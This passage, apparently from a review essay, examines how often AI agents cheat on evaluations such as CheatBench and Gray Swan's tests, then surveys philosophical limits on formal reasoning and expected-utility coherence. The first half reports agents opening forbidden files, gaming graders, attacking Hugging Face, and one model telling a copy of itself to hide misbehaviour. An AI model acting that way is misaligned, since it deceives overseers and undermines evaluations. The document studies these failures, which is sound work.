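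In Gray Swan's results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. Fakti.bg gives the same figures. CheatBench covered an earlier version of Astra, GPT-6, which scored 47 per cent, so the difference between the two Astra results could come from the change of model, the change of test, or both. Four models appear in both Gray Swan's results and CheatBench.

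| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 48.8%* | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 77.9% | 50.9% |

*Average of nine categories. The other CheatBench figures cover ten.

All four models score higher on CheatBench than on Gray Swan's test. This may be partly because CheatBench counts an attempt to look at forbidden material as cheating even if the agent never uses it. In its mathematics category, the agent has to prove an open conjecture and comes across an archive that claims to contain a proof. Reading the first few lines of that proof counts as cheating, even if the agent then rejects the proof and reports what it did. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 per cent of these episodes and in no more than 20 per cent of the episodes in any other category. Without mathematics,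 its average would be 5.6 per cent, which is close to its score on Gray Swan's test. Excluding mathematics barely changes Grok 4.7's score, so the definition of cheating cannot explain the whole gap.

CheatBench also puts agents in situations where honest work keeps failing. Its jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. Its writing grader passes only a near-copy of another candidate's text. Phan and colleagues made success look possible, so the agents do not know that honest work will fail. The results therefore describe what agents do when they have failed repeatedly and can cheat, which should produce more cheating than a job they can finish honestly. Gray Swan's storage task looks more like an ordinary job, where the danger is that the agent does it carelessly.

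Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect how often models cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, in which agents had access to a chess program they were not supposed to use. The original prompt referred to beating the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. When they changed that sentence to one about playing "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 to 15 per cent of games and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30 per cent to none. Each condition had only twenty games, but the drop for Astra is too large to attribute to chance.

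A model's cheating rate can also depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 42 per cent of CheatBench episodes with Meta's own harness and 97 per cent with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed between harnesses. A company that connects the same model to its own software may therefore get a very different rate.

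### Ability and training

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. If they always did, Goodhart's law would seem an unavoidable consequence of building better agents. AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each on tasks that involved breaking into simulated computer systems. All five cheated, including GPT-5.4 in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones, and AISI attributes the differences between models more to training than to ability.

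NIST describes a study with contrary results, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to pass without cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues also found that two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three current ones on the same tasks. The earlier models found fewer of the planted clues, as one would expect of less able agents. They also followed up a smaller share of the clues they found, which is harder to explain by ability. However, the earlier models were not reliably honest. Across all the photographs in the geolocation task, GPT-5 cheated 95 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

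Ability probably limits which shortcuts a model can find and carry out, while training has a large effect on whether it takes them. The clearest evidence is the change from Claude Opus 5 to its successor, Opus 5.5. Both ran in Anthropic's own harness, and the average across the nine categories they share fell from 48.8 to 11.3 per cent. Gray Swan's test also shows a fall. A successor model is seldom less able, so something else must have changed, most likely the training, though Anthropic may also have altered the harness.

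Such findings can date quickly, as CheatBench's history shows. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported on 22 September that the lowest cheating rate in the first results was 48.2 per cent. Within weeks, the addition of Opus 5.5 showed that not every leading agent cheats about half the time when tempted, as those results could have suggested.

Telling a model not to cheat also helps, though how much varies between models. Phan and colleagues did this by adding "Don't cheat!" to their prompts.

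| Model | Original prompt | With "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |

In a METR test from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, reward hacking rose from 80 to 95 per cent with an instruction to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended. GPT-6 Astra is evidently much better at obeying such a request. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers", and that imprecise instructions can then have unintended consequences. The user still has to foresee which shortcuts to forbid, which is again the problem of the incomplete objective. A general warning against cheating requires less foresight, and it was almost enough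 to stop Astra from cheating.

### What a low score can hide

A test of cheating is a proxy for honesty, and developers now have reason to do well on it. They could train a model on similar scenarios until it leaves planted files alone, without making it more honest outside such tests. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted".

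Anthropic probably did not train Opus 5.5 on CheatBench itself, because Reuters reported the model's launch on 22 September, the same day Infobae covered CheatBench's first results. But it could have used similar scenarios. Such training might produce real honesty or only a habit of not cheating in scenarios like these. The model's score on Gray Swan's test, which came out later and includes different situations, is some evidence that the improvement carries over to other situations. The evidence is limited, because the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent and both tests use staged scenarios.

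METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a developer that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse. METR would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. This concern has some basis, as the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

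By METR's reasoning, a model that cheats openly is misaligned and one that stops may be hiding something, so either outcome can seem alarming. METR responds to this difficulty by arguing that outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems, because tests before release cannot distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that hides it. Outsiders are far from having that access, as METR's own work shows. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

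Asking models about their cheating is little help. In AISI's tests, Help Net Security reports, models named their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, and some wrote down hardly any reasoning about the step where they cheated. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 75 per cent of the episodes where they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested, against 62 per cent of the rest. This counts against the idea that current models behave better when they think they are being tested. But the comparison covers only suspicions that the agents wrote down, so an agent that behaved well because it noticed the test without saying so would be counted among the rest.

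A developer or an outside tester could check whether a model was trained to pass a public test by writing new scenarios in private and comparing the model's results on the two sets. A model that does well on both has probably learned more than the answers to the public test. Gray Swan could do this because it sells private evaluations as well as publishing its own, but those sales also give it a commercial interest in developers' goodwill. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

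### Acemoglu's "distorted intelligence"

The economist Daron Acemoglu offers a general explanation of these failures in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*. Developers use reinforcement learning to push models towards narrow quantitative measures, such as users' approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Each round of training adjusts the whole model, so a gain on one measure may distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He suspects this makes models brittle and more likely to fail as people demand more of them. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work.

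Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He recommends using simpler measures that are harder to game, and limiting each application to one field, with measures calibrated to that field. He argues that a model optimised and used only for legal work should not cause wider trouble.

Part of this has good support. In experiments, models that learned to hack rewards also became more deceptive, which shows that training on one thing can damage behaviour elsewhere. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 supports his view that better training can reduce the problem. The brakes are also a fair description of one CheatBench episode, in which Opus 5 was designing a protein and had failed seven checks. It wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but its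 next action was to open the file. Whether such a lapse comes from a fixed wrong goal or from inconsistency is a separate question.

Acemoglu's suspicion that these systems are a house of cards is less convincing, and he says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. A brittle system should break down when a task becomes difficult, but these agents often became more resourceful. They found hidden tests, followed clues through several files and, in the Hugging Face case, coordinated in large numbers. Many could also state the rule they were breaking. If they understand what people want and are good at getting a high score by other means, they are competently pursuing the wrong objective. Making them more capable would not fix that and could increase the damage.

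This reply also weakens the case for narrow applications. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test in a single field, and METR's and AISI's tasks were also narrow, with precise measures of success. A model used only for legal work could still learn to cite cases that support its client and omit those that don't, if its reviewers rarely check. Simpler measures might make this easier, since they usually leave out more of what people want. Confining a model to one field would still limit the harm, because a legal model without tools for attacking computers can mislead a court but cannot break into another company. Acemoglu's remedy is therefore better at containing bad objectives than at correcting them.

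## Whether a messy world defeats formal reasoning itself

The designers of the fireball-dodging agent repaired it by making its faulty model of the game more random. Several philosophers and scientists argue that no such repair could be enough in the real world, because any formal model leaves out something that matters. If they are right, the competence claim holds for every agent that reasons with such models, even one with unlimited computing power.

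### Small and large worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave an early warning from within decision theory. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the axioms usually cited in support of expected-utility maximisation, but he intended them for what he called a small world, where an agent can list every possible outcome and everything it might later learn, and decide in advance what it would do in each case. Savage's motto for this was "Look before you leap". The opposite proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", applies in a large world, where some decisions can't be made in advance. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, quotes his father's remark that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess by the "Look before you leap" principle is "utterly beyond our power".

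Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with one another. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a gambler who bets on roulette because she feels lucky. If her bets are consistent, she satisfies the axioms, even though her probabilities are wrong and she loses money. Savage valued consistency because people can use it to test their hunches. When told that his own answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent, he revised them to make them consistent. But to test all their hunches this way, people have to work out what they would believe after every possible discovery. Nobody can do that in a large world, and Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory there.

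Binmore thinks economists have since forgotten this restriction. An agent in a large world will sometimes meet an event whose implications it never worked out, and it should then think again instead of mechanically updating its old probabilities. Nobody would blame Isaac Newton, for example, for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Binmore would keep Savage's theory as a modelling tool and give up only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in every situation.

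Chess shows that a world can be large in two senses. Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition, presumably because the rules settle what can happen. Savage thought chess was too large because nobody can examine every line of play. Computers can't either, since there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. Yet Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a tiny fraction of the possibilities and estimating the value of the positions it reached. A program can therefore fall far short of Savage's standard and still play better than any human. It is harder to say what happens when nobody can list the possibilities even in principle.

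The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon developed a theory of choice for agents that cannot examine everything. An agent with bounded rationality has limited time, information and computing power, so it "satisfices", meaning it takes the first option it finds that is good enough. A hiring committee satisfices if it reads applications in order of arrival and appoints the first person who meets a fixed standard. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, describe Simon's comparison of bounded rationality to a pair of scissors. One blade is the agent's rules of thumb and the other is the structure of its surroundings, and the two have to fit together. The committee's rule works well if good applicants are common, but badly if the best ones tend to apply on the last day.

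### Why explicit rules run out

Simon's agent still needs to know which rule of thumb fits its situation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar difficulty the centre of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), written when most AI researchers were trying to store knowledge as explicit facts and rules. His argument has four main steps:

1. Which facts matter, and how a rule applies to them, depends on the situation.
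2. A program that has only explicit facts and rules needs further rules to recognise the situation, and those rules need others in turn.
3. People avoid this regress because they rely on a background of bodily skills, habits and needs, most of which they have never put into words.
4. A program without that background will therefore lack ordinary human understanding, however many facts and rules it contains.

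Someone betting on a horse, for example, usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just argued with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, and a program that checked every conceivable one would never place its bet.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, describes the world as nebulous. Its categories have blurred edges, like a cloud's, but it also contains patterns people can use. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* illustrates his idea with a friend asking for a cup of coffee. A person needs no further explanation, while a robot or a corporate food service needs detailed instructions.

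Chapman argues that a formal method works only after someone has decided how its terms apply to the case at hand. He uses the term meta-rationality for the skill of choosing a method, noticing when it no longer fits, and changing it or combining it with others. For example, ranking applicants by their number of papers is a formal method, but it takes meta-rationality to decide whether a published dataset counts as a paper, or whether to count papers at all in a field where people write books. More rules for making these decisions would not remove the need for judgement, because someone would still have to decide when those rules apply. This is close to Scott's point that written schemes depend on practical knowledge they do not contain.

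Dreyfus and Chapman conclude that explicit rules are not enough, which is weaker than concluding that machines cannot succeed. Dreyfus accepted that a physical device might in principle reproduce what a nervous system does. Chapman argues against the belief that formal methods could be a complete guide to thought and action.

The argument about explicit rules largely doesn't apply to today's language models. Their developers write the training procedure, but the models acquire most of their knowledge from examples, and that knowledge is spread across billions of adjustable numbers. The computer follows exact rules of arithmetic when it multiplies those numbers, but Dreyfus's regress concerns rules about things in the world, such as horses and coffee.

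In the late 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart took neural networks seriously as an alternative to explicit rules, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a body and needs much like theirs. The vision model that learned to associate insects with foliage gives this doubt some support. However, this is a question about how well networks learn, which researchers can test and the regress of rules does not settle.

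### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a much stronger conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses their argument into roughly these steps:

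1. To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. AGI is therefore impossible, at least on computers.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Jonathan Simon's review of the book (2023) lists several features a complex system must have. For instance, a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing, and small initial differences may lead to large ones later.

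The formal core of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow a non-ergodic example. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting amount, while the typical player has about half a per cent of what they started with.

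Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. A model's error on its training examples is a good estimate of its future error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always be distributed differently from the training examples, and good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

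Their own example shows that this does not follow from non-ergodicity alone. The gamble's odds never change, so a program that had watched a thousand rounds could estimate the next round's odds accurately and work out how to profit. A player who stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round typically gains about 0.6 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns of this kind. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, and they would have to show that the world has too few for a useful model. The lack of a guarantee that a model will work also doesn't mean it will fail, since people act every day without guarantees.

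A model also does not have to be complete to be useful. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, allow that machines can partially emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison supports their critics. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. GraphCast is far from a complete copy of the atmosphere, but a farmer deciding whether to harvest on Thursday does not need one. A model's incompleteness supports the competence claim only if the missing parts make the model unfit for the agent's purpose.

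The weakest step is the first one, that engineers must emulate the system behind human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith infer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system because intoxication or disease in part of the brain can badly impair a person's thinking. This evidence shows that a human brain needs its parts to work together, but a system built differently might not need the same parts. Engineers can also build something without first having a theory of it, as when developers began training language models on text although nobody had a mathematical model of conversation.

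Some defenders of AGI reply that a brain appears to be a finite physical system, and that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any such system according to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture, and that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. They also answer an argument based on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They object that the theorem does not show that training will find that network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function at all. Both answers are good, but they only rebut two arguments that AGI must be possible and do not show that it is impossible.

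Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show AGI to be impossible in practice with current mathematics, not logically impossible. Human learning also poses a problem for their argument. A child with a finite brain learns from limited experience to handle situations that nobody prepared it for, so the world must be regular enough for at least one kind of finite learner. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a brain is a complex system and doesn't need a mathematical model to work. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how much of a brain's skill a network can learn from what people have written and done.

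### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues start from biology. Their premises are roughly these:

1. Organisms live in a large world, where an indefinite number of features may matter in any situation.
2. Before an organism can solve a problem by following rules, it has to pick out the features that do matter. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization.
3. No formal procedure can do this in general. Nobody can list all the candidate features in advance, the relevant ones share no common property, and deciding where to search is a new search problem that needs limits of its own.
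4. An algorithm always works within a frame of predefined terms and options, which people supply directly or through training data.
5. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so they must be doing something that no algorithm can fully capture.

Jaeger and colleagues' explanation is that organisms produce and maintain themselves. A bacterium has to stay alive, so nutrients are good for it and toxins are bad, and evolution has adapted its responses to both. A machine's goals come from people, and they think nothing can be relevant to a system that has no goals of its own. They call the idea of purely algorithmic systems that think and act like human beings "a pipe dream". Their conclusion, like Landgrebe and Smith's, covers machines in general, with an exception for artificial life. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI,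 it will come out of a biological laboratory.

The third premise repeats Dreyfus's regress. It is convincing against a program that has to calculate from scratch what is relevant, but less so against a system that has acquired habits of responding to some things and ignoring others. Bacteria acquired such habits through variation and selection, without anyone solving the regress. A network acquires its habits through repeated correction during training, a process similar enough to evolution that the argument has to address it.

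Jaeger and colleagues answer that people choose the training target, so the network never leaves the frame it was given. If someone provides several frames and rules for switching between them, Jaeger and colleagues count the whole set as one larger frame. But a language model's frame includes almost anything that people can put into text, which is a loose restriction, and people are also limited in what they can notice by their senses and brains. Jaeger and colleagues would say that an organism can extend its possibilities in ways nobody could have specified beforehand. Whether a trained network can do the same is in dispute.

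Jaeger and colleagues also call their case an incompleteness argument and compare it to Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Mathematicians have still proved a great many theorems since Gödel published that result in 1931. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization and deny only that it can capture the process in full. The competence claim depends mainly on how often the part it misses leads to a bad decision.

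### What the sceptics predicted

The clearest prediction is Landgrebe and Smith's claim, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), that nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in full generality. They gave three reasons: no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, there could never be enough data, and much of what speakers mean is not in their words. A machine with AGI would have to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the other person having to make a special effort because it is a machine. They expected machines to master dialogue only in "highly restricted contexts".

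That expectation was wrong. People now talk to language models about almost any subject, in ordinary sentences. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The conversations were short, and Landgrebe and Smith had already rejected Turing's test as a criterion. They can also still say that no machine has mastered dialogue "in its full generality". But people regularly misunderstand each other, so a standard that excludes every misunderstanding would exclude people too.

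In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark results are too unreliable to count against their position. Besides OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, they cite a study in which some commercial models could guess hidden wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which suggests they had seen the questions in training. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects this kind of contamination in all circumstances. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The optimizer's curse would inflate that result even if nobody had cheated. Landgrebe and Smith attribute these failures to Goodhart's law.

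Landgrebe and Smith are right that many scores deserve less trust. But an unreliable score is not evidence that a model lacks the ability, and the tests in OpenAI's audit that rejected correct repairs would have made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith also emphasise that leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, while similar models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, though they acknowledge that part of the gap reflects longer and harder tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Pro have also risen since its release, with OpenAI reporting 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

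METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to dismiss as a product of Goodhart's law, because it gives no credit for detected cheating. The estimate is shaky, and software is tidier than most work, but even the estimate's lower limit of 5 hours would mean the system is often competent at long tasks. Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-written code has high error rates and has contributed to outages, but a footnote in their work says that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

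Dreyfus was more cautious about predicting the future than his reputation suggests. He wrote in 1965 that chess programs could not yet play even at an amateur level. When one beat him two years later, he replied that he had only been describing the state of the field at the time.

Jaeger lists seven characteristics of general intelligence and holds that algorithms deal only with reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one knows. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found the bulletin board and the break-in, which nobody had listed among their options, and recognised that both could help. This is what relevance realization would look like to an observer. Other results fit Jaeger's view better. For example, the agent that deleted another team's file from shared storage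 overlooked or ignored something an experienced colleague would have checked.

Some of the sceptics' claims can't be tested with a benchmark. Jaeger allows that algorithms may outperform people on specific tasks, but counts their success as mimicry because their goals come from outside. No score could refute that, since it depends on where the goals came from and not on what the system does. Nor could a score refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines will never have a will or consciousness. The word "never" is also a problem, because a prediction with no end date can't be confirmed. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) contrasts the book with Elon Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years of 2020, and says this will happen "not by 2025, not ever". Only the first part of that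 could be confirmed, and Musk's forecast was indeed too early.

These claims may be true, but they do not support the competence claim. An agent that only mimics understanding can still make good coffee, and if it does, it has not failed by its own objective. However, success on a benchmark's finite set of tasks cannot prove that a system will cope with situations unlike any of them.

### Agents smaller than their world

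An agent's size and position also limit its reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through a controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, and such a model would have to include her and all her thoughts.

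The standard theory of rational agents describes Alexei. Its best-known formal version is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, rules out those that conflict with its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so it is larger than any of the worlds it considers.

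Bayesian learning usually assumes realizability, which means that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent starts with. Emmy cannot count on this, because even one complete hypothesis may be too big for her. She still has one useful guarantee. If she treats each hypothesis as a forecaster and initially gives one of them a probability of 1 in 1,000, her own forecasts will never fall more than about 10 bits behind that forecaster's in total. Falling one bit behind means giving half as much probability to what actually happened. However, all her forecasters may be wrong, and the guarantee is only as good as the best of them.

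Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability. Emmy's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, her probabilities may not match how often things happen, and she may misidentify causes. Suppose a coin is fair, but she considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or that it does so 60 per cent of the time. As she watches more tosses, she will become almost certain of the first hypothesis, then of the second, and so on without end. Yet her forecast of heads on the next toss always lies between 40 and 60 per cent, so it is never more than 10 points off, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

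An agent could also have the right model but be unable to work out what it implies. A chess player may know all the rules without knowing whether White can force a win. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, and the standard Bayesian agent has none, because it knows every consequence of its beliefs. Someone who has worked out more of the consequences than Emmy could offer her a set of bets that seem fair to her but guarantee that she loses money. More computing power would help her but would not remove the problem, because Gödel's result implies that no computer program can assign probabilities in a way that fits all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory.

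One proposal, logical induction, lowers the standard by protecting an agent only against bets that someone could find with a quick calculation. Demski and Garrabrant observe that human mathematicians seem to reason about unproved conjectures without special difficulty, even though nobody can fully explain how.

Some problems come from being part of the world, whatever the agent's size. Suppose Emmy is drawing a map of a road still under construction, and the builders will see her map and deliberately choose a different route. No map she publishes can be accurate, even if she is far cleverer than the builders. Players who can predict each other face a similar problem in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, and can avoid it by choosing at random.

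No agent inside its world can fully meet the usual definition of ideal rationality. This is a good argument against building a perfect maximiser, but it applies equally to people and puts no known limit on how competent an agent can be. An embedded agent could forecast markets, design drugs and plan campaigns better than any person and still fall short of the ideal. Demski and Garrabrant expect such agents to be possible, and want a theory that would help people trust them.

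Without realizability, existing theorems do not show that an agent like AIXI will act well, even when they bound its prediction errors. The Bayesian answer to the optimizer's curse also works only if the agent's beliefs about its own errors are accurate. A designer may therefore be unable to prove that an agent that has done well in every situation so far will do well in one that none of its hypotheses describes.

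## Whether capable agents pursue one consistent objective

An agent that falls short of ideal rationality could still pursue a single goal as well as it can. The coherence claim is that agents working in the real world will not come to have such a goal. Many AI safety researchers have assumed that advanced systems will, largely because of a theorem about choice and an argument about losing money.

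### From consistent choices to a utility function

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles with known probabilities, and it assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
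- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for other probabilities.

The theorem states that such an agent chooses as if it had given every outcome a number, called a utility, and always picked the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, and Paris to staying at home. Rome can be given a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The continuity axiom implies that the agent finds some gamble between Rome and home as good as Paris. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of Rome, Paris has a utility of 0.7. The other axioms ensure that utilities found this way predict the agent's remaining choices,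 so it will choose Paris over an even chance of Rome or home. The agent need not calculate anything, since the theorem describes only its choices.

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent owns a clock and prefers a lamp to the clock, a vase to the lamp, and the clock to the vase, which breaks transitivity. A dealer offers the lamp for the clock and a penny, then the vase for the lamp and a penny, then the clock for the vase and a penny. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is getting, and ends up with its original clock and three pence less. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump, and a thousand rounds of it would cost the agent £30.

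Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, drew a conclusion about advanced AI from arguments of this kind. In outline:

1. If an agent's preferences break one of the axioms, someone can lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss.
2. A highly capable agent will not accept certain losses, because its developers, its competitors or the agent itself will have removed such weaknesses.
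3. A highly capable agent will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if it maximised expected utility.

If this is right, the coherence claim is false of the most capable agents, whatever today's systems are like.

### Bales's objections

The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the argument fails, though he thinks better versions of it may survive.

The first step is false for the continuity axiom, because nobody has found a money pump against an agent that violates it. An agent that puts avoiding some disaster above everything else will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of it, just as it would to remove a 10 per cent risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return. This objection does little to weaken the coherence claim, because an agent that ranks one aim infinitely above the rest is, if anything, more single-minded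 than an expected-utility maximiser.

Bales's case against the second step is stronger. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards survive this because a money pump does harm only if somebody knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it and controls the things to be traded. That person usually has easier methods, such as lying or using better knowledge of the market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those.

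Satisfying the axioms also takes computing power that an agent could use for other things, such as learning about the stock market. An agent with cyclic preferences may not even want a successor without them. Suppose the agent prefers the clock to the vase, and its successor lacks that preference. The successor might pay to swap a clock for a vase, which the first agent would see as paying to make things worse.

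Even if the conclusion were true, it would not be enough to predict how the agent will behave. The dealer's seemingly irrational customer might value having a lamp on Monday, a vase on Tuesday and a clock on Wednesday, in which case it got exactly what it wanted for three pence. An observer can explain any behaviour this way by assigning a high utility to whatever the agent did. Predictions require further assumptions about which utility functions an advanced system is likely to have.

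Bales concludes that competition may push AI systems towards approximate expected-utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is a real risk. His last objection also creates a problem for the coherence claim, because if every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, nobody can show that an agent lacks one. The claim is testable only if it concerns a reasonably simple ranking of outcomes that stays the same across situations.

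### Neth's dilemma

Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory. Nobody can write down a utility function broad enough to capture what people value, and one narrow enough to write down is open to proxy failure. It affects people as well as machines, and Neth applies it to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

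Neth argues that the representation theorem does not remove the need to specify a utility function. The theorem shows that an agent that obeys the axioms maximises some utility function, but the axioms do not restrict what that function contains. The perfect maximiser that hired researchers by counting their papers satisfied all four axioms and still ruined the department, and an AI system could satisfy them and kill everyone.

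Telling the system to obey the axioms and also learn people's preferences does not help either, because under the theorem, learning an agent's preferences is equivalent to learning its utility function. The designer still has to convey that whole function to the system, and any mistake means the system has learned a proxy again.

Some developers hope that a language model can turn a person's description of what they want into scores or utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether such judgements agree with each other. For example, if a model judges that a tenant would value one flat at £900 a month and another at £800, it should also judge that £100 a month would compensate the tenant for taking the second flat instead. The paper reports that the judgements are not consistent in this way. A utility function built from them would depend partly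 on how the developer asked the questions.

Neth's dilemma supports the delegation claim and leaves the coherence claim open.

### Whether expected utility is the right standard

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether a rational agent needs a utility function. They focus on the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in London and a very different one in Edinburgh, and an extra £100 from the London employer would not change that. This person's preferences are incomplete rather than indifferent, because an extra £100 would decide between two jobs they valued equally.

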